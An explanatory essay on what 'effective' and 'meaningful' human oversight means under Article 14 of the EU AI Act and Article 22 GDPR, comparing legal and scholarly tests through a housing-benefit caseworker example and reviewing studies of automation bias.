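# Meaningful human oversight and human agency in the EU AI Act: what the undefined terms require and who should define them

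## What does the AI Act say about human oversight and agency?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on AI. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024, with its duties starting in stages. The Act bans a few practices, sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, adds transparency duties for some others and leaves most AI alone. Its human oversight requirements apply to high-risk systems. Providers must build these systems so that people can monitor them while they run and intervene, and the organisations that use them must assign suitable people to oversee them.

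None of that applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect six days earlier and postponed them to December 2027 at the earliest.

### A benefits office and its software

The Act classifies AI systems as high-risk in two ways. The first covers AI in products, such as medical devices, that the EU safety laws listed in Annex I already regulate. The second covers the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, including sorting job applications, scoring exams and rating people's credit. Point 5(a) of Annex III (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) covers AI that public authorities use to evaluate who is eligible for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them.

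Suppose a town's housing benefit office buys software that reads each claim and recommends approval, refusal or further investigation. Under the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, the company that developed the software and sells it under its own name is the provider, and the office, which uses it under its own authority, is the deployer. An office that commissions its own system and puts it into service under its own name is also a provider. The caseworker whom the office assigns to oversee the recommendations is the overseer, and the claimant is the affected person.

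Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, and not every tool a public agency uses is high-risk. The European Commission's examples of systems outside point 5(a) of Annex III include one that suggests support services and pre-fills the application forms, and one that only works out which official should assess a claim. A provider can also use the exemption in Article 6(3) if it concludes that a system listed in Annex III poses no significant risk and documents that assessment before putting the system on the market.

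### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Article 14 has five paragraphs in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. They primarily bind the provider. *Human oversight of AI systems*, an analysis in the Polish legal newsletter In Principle, bases this reading on Article 16(a), which makes providers responsible for their systems' compliance.

Paragraph 1 requires providers to design and develop a high-risk system, including with suitable interface tools, so that natural persons (human beings, not companies) can oversee it effectively for as long as it is in use. This requirement applies to the product, so a provider meets it by delivering software that people can oversee. Other provisions govern whether anyone in the benefits office actually does so. The standard depends on the word "effectively", but the paragraph gives no test for it, such as an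 error rate or a minimum share of cases that somebody has to read.

Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both when the system is used as intended and under "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Article 3 ties that misuse to predictable human behaviour, so it would plausibly include caseworkers who start treating the recommendation as the decision because the queue is long. The paragraph particularly emphasises risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy, so oversight is partly a backstop for those requirements. Since the text sets an aim rather than a required result, one wrongful refusal would not by itself show a breach.

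Under paragraph 3, the measures must be commensurate with the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context of use. The provider has to identify the measures before sale, and can build them in where that is technically feasible, leave the deployer to carry them out, or do both. For the benefits software, a built-in measure might be a screen that shows the documents behind each recommendation next to a button for rejecting it. A measure for the benefits office to carry out might be a rule that a second caseworker reads every proposed refusal. "Autonomy" in paragraph 3 means the software's autonomy, and Article 14 does not mention human autonomy.

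Paragraph 4 is the nearest thing in the Act to a description of what overseers do. The provider must supply the system in such a way that they are able, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) to understand the system's capacities and limitations properly and to monitor its operation, so that they can detect and deal with anomalies and unexpected performance. A caseworker should know, say, that the software does badly on self-employed claimants.
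- (b) to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much, particularly where the system only informs or recommends.
- (c) to interpret the output correctly, with the help of whatever interpretation tools exist. If the screen shows "72", is that a probability or a rank?
- (d) to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output.
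- (e) to intervene in the system's operation, or to bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

An inspector can easily check for a stop button and an override function. Points (a) to (c) are harder to check because they concern the overseer's state of mind, and the Act does not define the adverbs that set the required level ("properly", "duly", "correctly"). Point (b) requires only that the overseer be able to stay aware of a tendency, not that they be able to resist it. Point (d) gives the overseer the power to disagree but does not mention the time a person would need to form a disagreement. The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" gives the provider of a less risky system room to argue for less of all these abilities.

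Recital 73, one of the numbered reasons that precede the articles, describes a somewhat more demanding design than Article 14. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 73*, measures should guarantee "where appropriate" that the system has operational constraints it cannot override and that it responds to the human operator. Systems should also include mechanisms that guide the overseer on whether, when and how to intervene. Article 14 has no equivalent of those operational constraints. In Principle interprets "where appropriate" to mean that legislators did not intend to require these functions in every high-risk system.

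Paragraph 5 sets the article's only numerical threshold. It covers remote biometric identification systems, which recognise people, typically at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other features with a database. (Unlocking a phone with a face is verification, a separate category.) A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Recital 73 softens this requirement a little. The two people may come from the same organisation, one of them may be the person operating the system, and an automatic log entry for each verification can be a sufficient record.

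The two-person check does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, but only where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. These are the fields where a false match could lead to an arrest or a refused entry. Even when the exception applies, a separate rule on the European Commission's *Article 26* page bars law enforcement from taking a decision with adverse legal effect on a person based solely on the output of a system that searches recorded footage.

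### The deployer's side: Article 26(2)

Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as "the necessary support". For the benefits office, that presumably means someone who knows the housing rules and the software's weaknesses, and who can overrule a recommendation without being penalised for it. The provision does not mention time. A court could easily read "necessary support" to include it, but the wording does not settle the question. Under Article 26(3), deployers remain free to organise their own resources and activities when they implement the oversight measures that the provider has indicated.

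The AI Act leaves open whether deployers must actually oversee the systems they use. *In Principle* sets out the literal reading. Article 14 requires providers to make oversight possible. Article 26(1) requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, but a careless provider might not mention oversight in them. Article 26(2) specifies who should oversee the system, but not whether or when anyone must. No provision plainly says that deployers shall ensure effective oversight during use. The two-person check does expressly bind deployers, but it seems to be an exception, which suggests that they have no general duty to oversee.

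The newsletter rejects that reading for good reasons. Article 13(3)(d) requires the instructions to set out the oversight measures, so a deployer that must follow the instructions must also apply those measures. Article 27 requires certain deployers to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights and describe how they implement oversight, which would make little sense if oversight were optional. The recitals also treat oversight as necessary for controlling risk. On this view, Article 26(3) lets the office decide how to carry out oversight but does not let it skip oversight altogether.

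A court would probably accept that reading. It still has a practical weakness, because the office's duty depends largely on instructions that the provider wrote. If the instructions recommend that staff "review outputs regularly", the office can comply with cursory checks, and the question is again whether the provider met the standard of "effectively".

The Act gives claimants almost no role in human oversight. They appear in Article 14 only as people whose health, safety or rights may be at risk. Article 26(11) requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system makes, or helps to make, decisions about them, but it does not give them a role in overseeing the system. The Act's provisions on manipulation and on explanations are in other articles.

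### The missing definitions

Article 3 of the AI Act defines 70 terms, including "floating-point operation", "deep fake" and "CE marking", but not "human oversight", "human agency" or "effective". It had 68 definitions before the Omnibus, which reworded the definition of "safety component" and added definitions of small and medium-sized enterprises and small mid-caps. Article 3 uses "affected persons" in its definition of AI literacy but does not define the term. It defines "informed consent" only for people who take part in real-world tests of AI systems.

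Article 14 states the aim of human oversight and lists what overseers must be able to do, but it does not specify how well they must do it. The word "meaningful", familiar from debates on data protection and autonomous weapons, appears in neither Article 14 nor Article 26. Anyone who argues that the Act requires "meaningful" oversight must therefore base the argument on the word "effectively".

The Act gives even less guidance on "human agency", a phrase that Articles 3, 14 and 26 do not use. It comes from Recital 27, which the Council of the European Union published with the final text of the Act in 2024. The recital explains "human agency and oversight" as a single expression, meaning that people should develop and use AI as a tool that serves people, respects human dignity and personal autonomy, and works in a way that humans can appropriately control and oversee. This describes how AI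 systems should work, but it does not define agency separately or specify what a person must be able to do to count as having it. The word "appropriately" also raises the same problem as "effectively".

Recital 27 also has little legal force. The explainer *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* says that recitals are not binding on their own, though authorities and courts read the articles in light of them. Recital 27 attributes the gloss to an expert group, calls that group's principles "non-binding", and says they should inform the design of AI models "when possible". Its firmest instruction is that the principles should serve as a basis for codes of conduct, and it encourages standards bodies, among others, to take them into account. A claimant could ask a court to read "fundamental rights" in Article 14(2) with personal autonomy in mind, but could not sue for a breach of Recital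 27.

### The 2019 Guidelines and their three modes

The expert group was the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, an independent body that the Commission appointed. It published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in 2019, two years before the Commission proposed the Act. PANELFIT's *Human agency and oversight*, a page from an EU-funded research project, quotes the relevant passage, in which the group says AI systems should support human autonomy and decision-making by "supporting the user's agency", fostering fundamental rights and allowing for human oversight.

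That passage in the Guidelines says systems should *support* agency, as part of a "democratic, flourishing and equitable society", while the recital says they should *respect* autonomy. This is arguably a weaker demand, since a system can respect someone's autonomy by leaving them alone. However, the Guidelines passage refers to the user, who in the benefits office is the caseworker, whereas the recital refers to "people", which can include the claimant.

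The Guidelines also describe three modes of oversight, which In Principle summarises. With a human in the loop, a person takes an active part in each run of the process, so a caseworker decides every claim. With a human on the loop, the software can decide claims while staff monitor it and intervene when something looks wrong. With a human in command, people keep high-level control over whether, when and how to use the system. In Principle assumes that overseers in this last mode do not look at individual cases. Its example is a system that awards pay rises, where the overseers check only that the overall results stay within some level of parity.

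Article 14 names none of these modes. In Principle finds that the Act seems to impose one expressly only in the two-person check for remote biometric identification, which puts humans in the loop. For the benefits office, the choice of mode looks open, within limits. Point (d) of paragraph 4 requires that overseers be able to reverse an output "in any particular situation", and a manager who sees only monthly refusal rates could hardly do that for one family's claim. Command alone would therefore be hard to defend, though a provider could argue for it from the phrase "as appropriate and proportionate". EU data protection law separately restricts fully automated decisions.

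### When the duties start, and what the Omnibus changed

The Omnibus sets separate dates for the two routes into the high-risk category and special rules for systems that reach the market before those dates.

| High-risk system | When the oversight duties apply |
|---|---|
| New system for an Annex III use (benefits, recruitment, credit) | From 2 December 2027 |
| New system under the Annex I product route (such as medical devices) | From 2 August 2028 |
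| Older system intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030, or on a significant design change if that comes sooner |
| Any other older system | Only on a significant design change |

The stated reasons for the delay are that technical standards and national authorities were not ready on time. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had been published by then.

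Whether the rules for older systems apply depends on when the first unit of the same type and model reached the EU market. If the supplier of the benefits software makes its first sale in November 2027, the town can install an identical copy in 2029 and still have until August 2030 to comply. A private bank with an unchanged credit-scoring system from before December 2027 has no deadline to comply.

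The Omnibus did not amend Article 14 or Article 26, but it did change how the Act's requirements apply to some products. A new Article 2(13) allows the Commission to limit the application of specific requirements, including Article 14, for AI on the product route where sector law already protects people at least as well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to adopt the details. The Act's requirements no longer apply directly to machinery, and the Commission must write corresponding ones into the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Neither change affects the benefits office, which the Act covers through Annex III.

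The Omnibus did weaken the AI literacy requirement. Article 4, which has applied since February 2025, originally required all providers and deployers to *ensure* a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. It now requires them to "take measures to support the development" of AI literacy, without having to guarantee any specific level in any individual. The European Parliament and Council justify this change by citing the burden on smaller companies. The definition in Article 3 still includes affected persons among those who should have AI literacy, but the duty in Article 4 covers only staff and others who operate or use systems on the organisation's behalf.

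Once Article 26(2) applies, the softer Article 4 is unlikely to excuse a deployer, such as a benefits office, that assigns oversight to someone who is untrained or barely understands the system. Article 26(2) separately requires competence and training, and the Omnibus did not change it. The disclaimer in Article 4 is limited to "this obligation", meaning the one in Article 4 itself. There is still some tension between the new wording and Recital 91, which, as In Principle quotes it, connects the overseer's competence with "an adequate level of AI literacy".

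## What makes human oversight meaningful?

The word "meaningful", which Article 14 does not use, has several competing meanings. Data protection authorities use it to distinguish real decisions from rubber-stamping. In the debate on autonomous weapons, it distinguishes controlling a machine from merely being present while it operates. Researchers who study Article 14 have proposed further tests since 2024, and the same person can pass one test and fail another.

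Suppose a housing benefit office uses software to score each claim, and a caseworker may override any score with one click. The office allows two minutes per file, which comes to 240 files in an eight-hour day without breaks. Is the caseworker's oversight meaningful?

### Token involvement under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, contains the most established test. Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them about as seriously. Refusing housing benefit has a legal effect. The Court of Justice of the EU (2023) confirmed in its SCHUFA judgment that this right works as a ban, so a claimant does not have to invoke it.

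The ban has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, based on the person's explicit consent, or authorised by EU or national law with suitable safeguards. A benefits office has no contract with its claimants, and someone who needs help with the rent can hardly consent freely. The office would therefore need a law that allows it to fully automate its decisions. According to the SCHUFA judgment, the safeguards in such a law must include at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express a view and to challenge the decision.

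Article 22 bans only decisions that are "solely" automated. If any human involvement were enough, an office could avoid the ban by having someone click a button. The EU's data protection authorities tried to prevent this in their guidelines on automated decisions (WP251), last revised in February 2018. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, a post by Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), quotes the central passage, under which an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". If someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. Oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The person needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

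The guidelines mix two kinds of requirement here. A person has authority and competence before opening a file, and an office can document both in a job description. Whether that person influences the result and pays attention to the data can differ from case to case, so a job description cannot document it.

The passage does not mention time, but the AEPD lists it among the means a reviewer must have for each decision, along with information, suitable software and a procedure for stepping in before the decision takes effect. Its example is a reviewer who must check 100 reports of 100 pages every day, or 21 pages per minute. The authority considers this generally unfeasible, however competent and well qualified the reviewer is. It also recommends looking for pressure on the reviewer. An employer that has spent heavily on a system may discourage staff from questioning it or cap the number of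 outputs they can dispute.

All this is guidance, and a court could disagree. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, identifies a more basic weakness. The GDPR demands meaningful intervention but sets no quality requirements for the human who intervenes, and the people affected have no influence over how well their cases are reviewed. The organisation is also the first to judge whether its own reviewers' involvement is meaningful. If it decides that it is, it can treat Article 22 as inapplicable and stop telling people about the automated part of the process. Outsiders then have little chance of finding out that the judgement was wrong.

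### When the score is the decision

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused a loan to a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for her data. It told her her score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

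If that argument had succeeded, the agency would not have had to tell OQ how it calculated the score, because it had made no decision, and the bank that made the decision generally would not know. The Court of Justice of the EU closed this gap in December 2023 by holding that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it. The judges relied on the German court's finding that an insufficient score led the bank to refuse the loan in almost all cases, and the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the score counted as a decision because of this finding.

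The judgment shifts attention to what the bank's employees did, rather than what they could have done. Presumably an employee had the power to approve OQ's loan despite the score, but the score still counted as a decision.

It's less clear how far this reasoning extends. The judges set no threshold for "strongly" and did not say what kind of human review would have been enough. They were also concerned about circumvention where three parties are involved. A benefits office that runs the software and decides claims itself is a simpler case, because the claimant can direct every request to the office. A court could extend SCHUFA to such an office, and the "actual influence" test in WP251 supports much the same result, but the judgment does not settle the question.

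A high rate of agreement also does not show whether oversight is meaningful. A careful caseworker who checks a very accurate system will agree with it in almost all cases, and so will one who never reads the files. Assessing whether oversight reduces risk requires distinguishing between the two. The judges did not have to do this, because Article 22 applies to both good and bad scores.

### Article 22 is still unamended

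Article 22 of the GDPR remained unchanged as of late October 2026. The Digital Omnibus that became law in July amended the AI Act. The GDPR amendments are in a separate proposal from the same package, which the Commission published in November 2025. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reported on 12 October that this proposal had not yet reached trilogue, where Parliament and Council negotiate a common text.

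The Commission wanted to restructure the article, but the member states resisted. In March, *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, noted that a draft Council compromise appeared to drop the change. The Council of the EU's April working paper, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes a version that keeps the ban and its limited exceptions. That version also adds a recital on contracts, under which an automated decision can count as "necessary" even if a human could have made it.

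The member states then agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The contract recital would help banks and insurers far more than a benefits office. The April paper describes no change to the word "solely" in Article 22, so the tests in WP251 and SCHUFA would still apply under that version.

### Meaningful human control

The weapons debate started from a different worry, that a machine might kill people and nobody would be answerable. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, cite a 2021 European Parliament report according to which humans must always be able to exert meaningful control over AI-enabled weapons. They explain that the purpose of such control in this context is to allocate responsibility for the loss of life.

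The phrase "meaningful human control" leaves "control" undefined. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed an influential account with two conditions. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. A weapon that cannot recognise surrender fails this condition because it cannot respond to a reason not to fire. Under the tracing condition, the system's actions must be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands its capabilities and their own responsibility for its effects.

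Neither condition requires a person at a stop button. A system could be under meaningful human control while it runs unattended, as long as it reliably responds to the right reasons and someone suitable answers for it. A person with a stop button may still lack control, for example if the machine acts on considerations they would reject and they can't tell when it does.

The idea applies fairly naturally to public benefits. Suppose the housing rules make an exception for people who have just left a violent partner, but the software has no field for it. Unless a caseworker notices and acts, the process fails to track a reason that the legislature thought important. But much depends on whose reasons count as relevant, since software designed to cut spending, as a manager wishes, also responds to human reasons.

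### What the overseer needs

Tracking and tracing concern a whole system of people and machines. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, look at the individual overseer instead. The team of computer scientists, philosophers, psychologists and lawyers starts from the premise that the main objective of oversight is to mitigate risk, and works out what a person would need in order to do that reliably. An overseer is effective if and only if they have all of the following:

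- Causal power. They can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button does not count, and neither does an override that the organisation ignores by default.
- Epistemic access. They know enough about the situation to recognise a risk and to choose an action that would reduce it. They do not need perfect knowledge.
- Self-control. They can decide on an action and follow through. Exhaustion can take this away, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
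- Fitting intentions. They want to reduce the risks, with due regard for other people's interests. A racist who oversees university admissions could have every other quality on this list and still make the outcomes worse.

Causal power, epistemic access and self-control are also the paper's conditions for moral responsibility. On this account, an overseer is therefore effective if they are morally responsible and have fitting intentions. If the office gives a caseworker too little time to find out what is wrong with a file, the caseworker is not morally responsible for missing it. The manager who set the pace may well be responsible, if they knew what effect it would have and could have changed it.

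These conditions cover more than the passage in WP251 does. Its authority requirement corresponds roughly to causal power, and its competence requirement makes epistemic access more likely, but it has no counterpart to self-control or fitting intentions. Article 14 comes closer to covering all four. Sterz and colleagues match its override and stop functions to causal power and self-control, and its provisions on understanding the system and its output to epistemic access. They find little equivalent for fitting intentions, since the law governs what people do. They also note that Article 14(4) covers the system's output but not its input. In a benefits office, for example, a caseworker who doesn't know that the software skipped an illegible payslip has no reason to doubt the score.

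According to the paper, time pressure undermines the conditions, mainly by limiting what the overseer can know. In extreme cases, such as when an override is available only for a split second, it also removes the overseer's causal power.

Sterz and colleagues accept that "sufficient" knowledge and "fitting" intentions are no more precise than "effectively". They say the vagueness is intentional, because a factory robot and an admissions tool call for different levels of oversight, and they leave open how much effectiveness is enough. Their conditions are useful for identifying what an overseer is missing, but an inspector who has to decide whether to fine somebody would still need a threshold.

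### Gates and switches

Overseers with all four qualities can still have different roles in the process. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, classify human involvement by what would happen if the person did nothing. Involvement is constitutive if the process cannot produce an effective decision without the person. It is corrective if the process reaches a decision by default and the person can prevent or change it. They compare a constitutive human to a gate and a corrective one to a switch.

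Baum and Laux use the distinction between constitutive and corrective oversight to clarify the terms "in the loop" (constitutive) and "on the loop" (corrective). An older scale of automation places a computer that acts once a human approves just one level below a computer that acts unless a human vetoes it in time. Baum and Laux argue that the human's role changes in kind between those levels.

In the benefits office, a default setting can determine whether the caseworker is a gate or a switch, even if the screen looks identical. The caseworker is a gate if no letter goes out until they click, so an unread file waits in the queue. If the recommendation instead takes effect when the two minutes run out, the caseworker is a switch and an unread file becomes a refusal.

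On their account, the wording of Article 22 GDPR naturally calls for a gate, meaning a person who must approve every decision, while Article 14 of the AI Act calls for someone who is ready and able to use a switch. They define a human overseer as a person who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to consciously monitor the AI and intervene to substantially reduce the risks it creates. Someone who approves every decision unread does not meet this definition. Effective corrective oversight may therefore protect people better than a perfunctory gate.

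The contrast between the two laws is less sharp than this suggests, because perfunctory gates already don't count under WP251. The claim that oversight is corrective by definition also fits Article 14 imperfectly. Its provision on automation bias singles out systems that supply recommendations for decisions people make, so the legislators evidently expected some overseers to be the decision-makers themselves. Baum and Laux, who do not set out to interpret the Act's terms, allow one person to be both decision-maker and overseer. They warn that the roles conflict, since someone who has to keep the process moving is badly placed to question it. They propose adding an independent overseer elsewhere in the organisation or designing the software to reveal disagreements.

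Timing also matters, because an overseer can stop a refusal only before it takes effect. A manager who reviews last month's refusals can have the software adjusted for next month, which counts as corrective involvement but comes too late for the decisions already made.

### Counting the harm

Unlike the tests so far, which don't require proof that anyone is better off, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) judges the effectiveness of oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Its framework, whose contributors include Baum and Laux, defines oversight as a deliberate activity with the goal of sufficiently mitigating the risks of using an AI system for a specific task.

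Oversight can achieve this in three increasingly demanding ways. In a handover, people take over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In error detection, they identify bad outputs and decide whether to override them. In synergy, they correct bad outputs and keep good ones reliably enough that the human and the system together do better than either would alone.

Synergy is on the list because overseers make mistakes too. Suppose the software gets 12 of the day's 240 files wrong. A caseworker who corrects three of those but wrongly changes one good result reduces the number of errors to ten. If they wrongly change four good results instead, the number rises to 13, however well trained they are. Severity also matters, so preventing one eviction could outweigh several small overpayments.

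A considerable advantage of this criterion is that an office cannot meet it merely by adding an overseer to its organisation chart. But it is hard to apply, because the office has to know the right answer in each case and estimate what would have happened without the overseer. A low number of errors may be due to good software, good oversight or a run of easy claims. The criterion is also of little help before the system is in use, when the provider has to design the oversight measures. The framework partly makes up for this by listing human, technical and organisational factors that help oversight, including the time available.

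Gaube and colleagues also spread oversight over several layers. Someone may correct individual outputs as they appear, developers may watch for patterns across thousands of cases, and a compliance officer may enforce the rules. On this view, it can be a mistake to focus on whether one caseworker is effective, since a caseworker's weakness matters less if someone else catches systematic errors quickly. Even so, the framework warns that badly designed oversight can make individuals responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

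### What is oversight for?

The harm-based framework and the four conditions share the premise that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk. Many scholars disagree. Corrêa and colleagues find that the specialised literature often describes the aim of oversight as preserving human autonomy, understood as a right of self-determination.

They add three arguments of their own, all connected with fairness. The first is that people can correct errors and bias, which is still an argument about risk. The second is accountability, since an AI system has no legal personality and somebody has to answer for what it does. The third is empathy. In their example, a teacher talks to a student with poor marks, learns that the student is struggling at home, and extends a deadline, which a rigid assessment would not have allowed.

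Sterz and colleagues see no inherent conflict, at first glance, between risk reduction and these other goals. In most offices today that is probably right, because a caseworker with knowledge, time and power serves all of them. The goals conflict when the software makes fewer mistakes than the caseworkers and the caseworkers' overrides do more harm than good. The office should then remove the override if oversight is only for reducing risk, but keep the caseworker and accept some loss of accuracy if a person's judgement or answerability has value of its own.

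Two arguments support valuing human oversight only for the risk it reduces. A family that wrongly loses its housing benefit gains little from knowing that a human was involved. Valuing human presence for itself also makes it easier to legitimise a poor system by adding a person to it, a danger that critics of oversight have long stressed.

Even a claimant whom the office correctly refuses may have a legitimate interest in a hearing, an explanation and a person who takes responsibility for the decision. An error count would not measure any of these. But a back-office caseworker whom the claimant never meets hardly provides them. The arguments from dignity and accountability seem to support a right to reach someone and contest the decision more than they support having someone monitor the system.

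Article 14(2) supports the risk reading because it defines the aim of oversight in terms of risk. Corrêa and colleagues observe that the Act, unlike the 2019 Ethics Guidelines, does not explicitly make autonomy an objective of oversight.

However, Article 14(2) also covers risks to "fundamental rights", so it supports much of the broader view. Levitina counts dignity, autonomy, non-discrimination and good administration among the rights that automated decisions threaten, and the EU Charter explicitly protects dignity. A provider that considers only wrong scores therefore reads the provision too narrowly. But Article 14(2) does not support the idea that a human's presence is valuable even when it protects nobody.

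Article 22 GDPR rests on similar reasoning, even though it looks more like a rule about dignity. The Court of Justice of the EU described the article's purpose as protecting individuals against the particular risks that automated processing poses to their rights and freedoms, including the risk of discrimination.

### The caseworker with two minutes

The power to override and the two-minute limit are enough to settle some of these tests, but others depend on a further fact about the office. Suppose a typical file has 30 pages of payslips, bank statements and tenancy papers.

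| Test | What decides it | Verdict on the caseworker |
|---|---|---|
| WP251, authority | Can they change the result? | Pass |
| WP251, relevant data and actual influence | Do they consider the file, and does it affect the result? | Probably fail on a typical file |
| AEPD, time | 30 pages in two minutes, or 15 pages per minute | Very probably fail |
| SCHUFA | How often does a refusal follow a low score? | If almost always, the score may itself be the decision |
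| Tracking | Can facts that the software ignores still change the result? | Fail, unless they are obvious at a glance |
| Tracing | Does someone understand the process and answer for it? | Possible pass, through a manager |
| Sterz and colleagues | Is any of the four conditions missing? | Fail on epistemic access |
| Baum and Laux | What happens if nobody clicks, and could they intervene effectively? | Gate or switch, but probably not an overseer |
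| Gaube and colleagues | Is there sufficiently less harm than without them? | Open, with a pass possible |

The sharpest conflict is between the tests of knowledge and the test of harm. In two minutes, a caseworker can spot an income with an extra zero or a family of five that the software has recorded as one person. A caseworker who catches only such errors does not understand most of the files, so they fail the test of epistemic access and probably the one in WP251. They may still prevent several bad refusals a week. That would reduce the risks, but whether it would mitigate them "sufficiently" is a matter of judgement.

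The same disagreement affects how the office should use its staff. Suppose 40 of the 240 files are proposed refusals. If the caseworker read only those, each would get 12 minutes instead of two, and wrongful refusals would probably fall. Judged by harm, this looks like a clear improvement. But Article 22 applies to each decision separately, and the 200 approvals would go out without human involvement. Approvals also have legal effects, for instance by fixing an amount that may be too low, so the office would need a law that permits it to automate them.

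Who is responsible also depends on the test. The tracing condition can hold if a manager understands the software and accepts responsibility for the two-minute rule. The caseworker would still be ineffective and, on the four-condition account, could not be blamed for what they had no time to see. Someone could therefore be accountable for an office's mistakes even though no one there was able to prevent them.

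The provider might still have complied with Article 14, which is mainly about the product, because the software has a working override and perhaps an excellent screen. The office chose the time limit, so the failure would more naturally fall under the deployer's duties in Article 26(2) or under Article 22 GDPR. The provider's position is weaker if it marketed the software by promising two-minute reviews, because it could then hardly call hasty use unforeseeable.

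Most of these verdicts would also depend on the case. Two minutes is enough for a one-page renewal from a pensioner whose income has not changed, but far too short for a claim from a self-employed person with three bank accounts. It therefore matters a great deal whether the two minutes are an average or a limit. If they are an average, a caseworker who clears the renewals in 30 seconds and spends 20 minutes on the difficult claim could pass nearly every test in the table, at the same cost to the office.

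## How well do human overseers catch AI errors?

The share of AI errors that people catch varies widely between experiments. Clinicians reading knee scans reached the right diagnosis in about two thirds of the cases their AI got wrong, while inexperienced radiologists reading mammograms did so in only a fifth. Bank and recruitment staff mostly ignored their AI, even when its advice was good.

Psychologists noticed over-reliance on machines long before modern AI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 1999 study by Skitka and colleagues, in which flight crews followed automated recommendations that they would not have made themselves and cross-checked less when the automation was present. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI systems that audit software, distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow incorrect advice, from errors of omission, in which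 they miss a problem that the system did not flag. A caseworker makes the first kind of error by confirming a wrongful refusal, and the second by overlooking a missing payslip because the software raised no alarm.

### Green's objection

Ben Green argued in 2022 that policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms can do harm because they "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government". As Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) recount in *Humanwashing*, Green thought these policies rest on "an uninterrogated assumption" that people can oversee algorithms effectively, and that they lack empirical evidence that oversight improves anything. The requirement may still look like a safeguard, so an agency can adopt a flawed tool and avoid accountability for the damage by pointing to the official who reviews its output.

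Experiments can test the part of this argument about what overseers can do. The other part is about how agencies use the appearance of control. It could hold even if overseers caught most errors, because an agency could still use them to deflect blame for the rest.

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues covered over a hundred studies of people working with AI. As Wilson and colleagues summarise it, human-AI combinations did significantly worse on average than the better of the human or the AI working alone. The combinations lost performance in decision tasks and gained in creative ones. They also lost performance where the AI outperformed the people, and gained where the people did at least as well as the AI.

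That last pattern makes sense if people override partly at random. When an AI is right in 95% of cases, a random override almost always replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

Article 14 is about adding a person to a system, so the natural comparison is between the two together and the system alone. The meta-analysis doesn't imply that caseworkers should switch their software off, because a person working with an AI can do worse than the AI alone and still do better than the person alone.

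### Forty clinicians and 200 knee scans

The results of individual experiments differ widely from the average. In *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2023) asked 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals to look for ruptures of a knee ligament on 200 MRI scans. Each clinician read every scan twice, in random order and 14 days apart, once with the AI's diagnosis and once without. The screen showed the AI's confidence level. Before the test, the researchers gave the clinicians examples of wrong AI diagnoses and told them not to rely on the system completely, particularly when its confidence was low.

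With the AI, average accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%, and average reading time fell from 14 seconds to 9.4 seconds. The clinicians still made 290 mistakes in 8,000 assisted readings. Wang and colleagues count 132 of those mistakes (45.5%) as automation bias, because the AI was wrong and the clinician, who had diagnosed the same scan correctly without it, also got it wrong.

The 45.5% is a share of a small number of remaining mistakes. The AI prevented far more mistakes than it caused. In 833 readings, the AI was right, and the clinician got the case right with its help but wrong without it.

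The figure also includes some ordinary inconsistency, because people who read a difficult scan twice don't always give the same answer. In about 64 readings, a clinician was wrong alone but right in the assisted round, even though the AI was wrong. The AI probably didn't cause those corrections, so some of the 132 changes from right to wrong may also have been unrelated to it.

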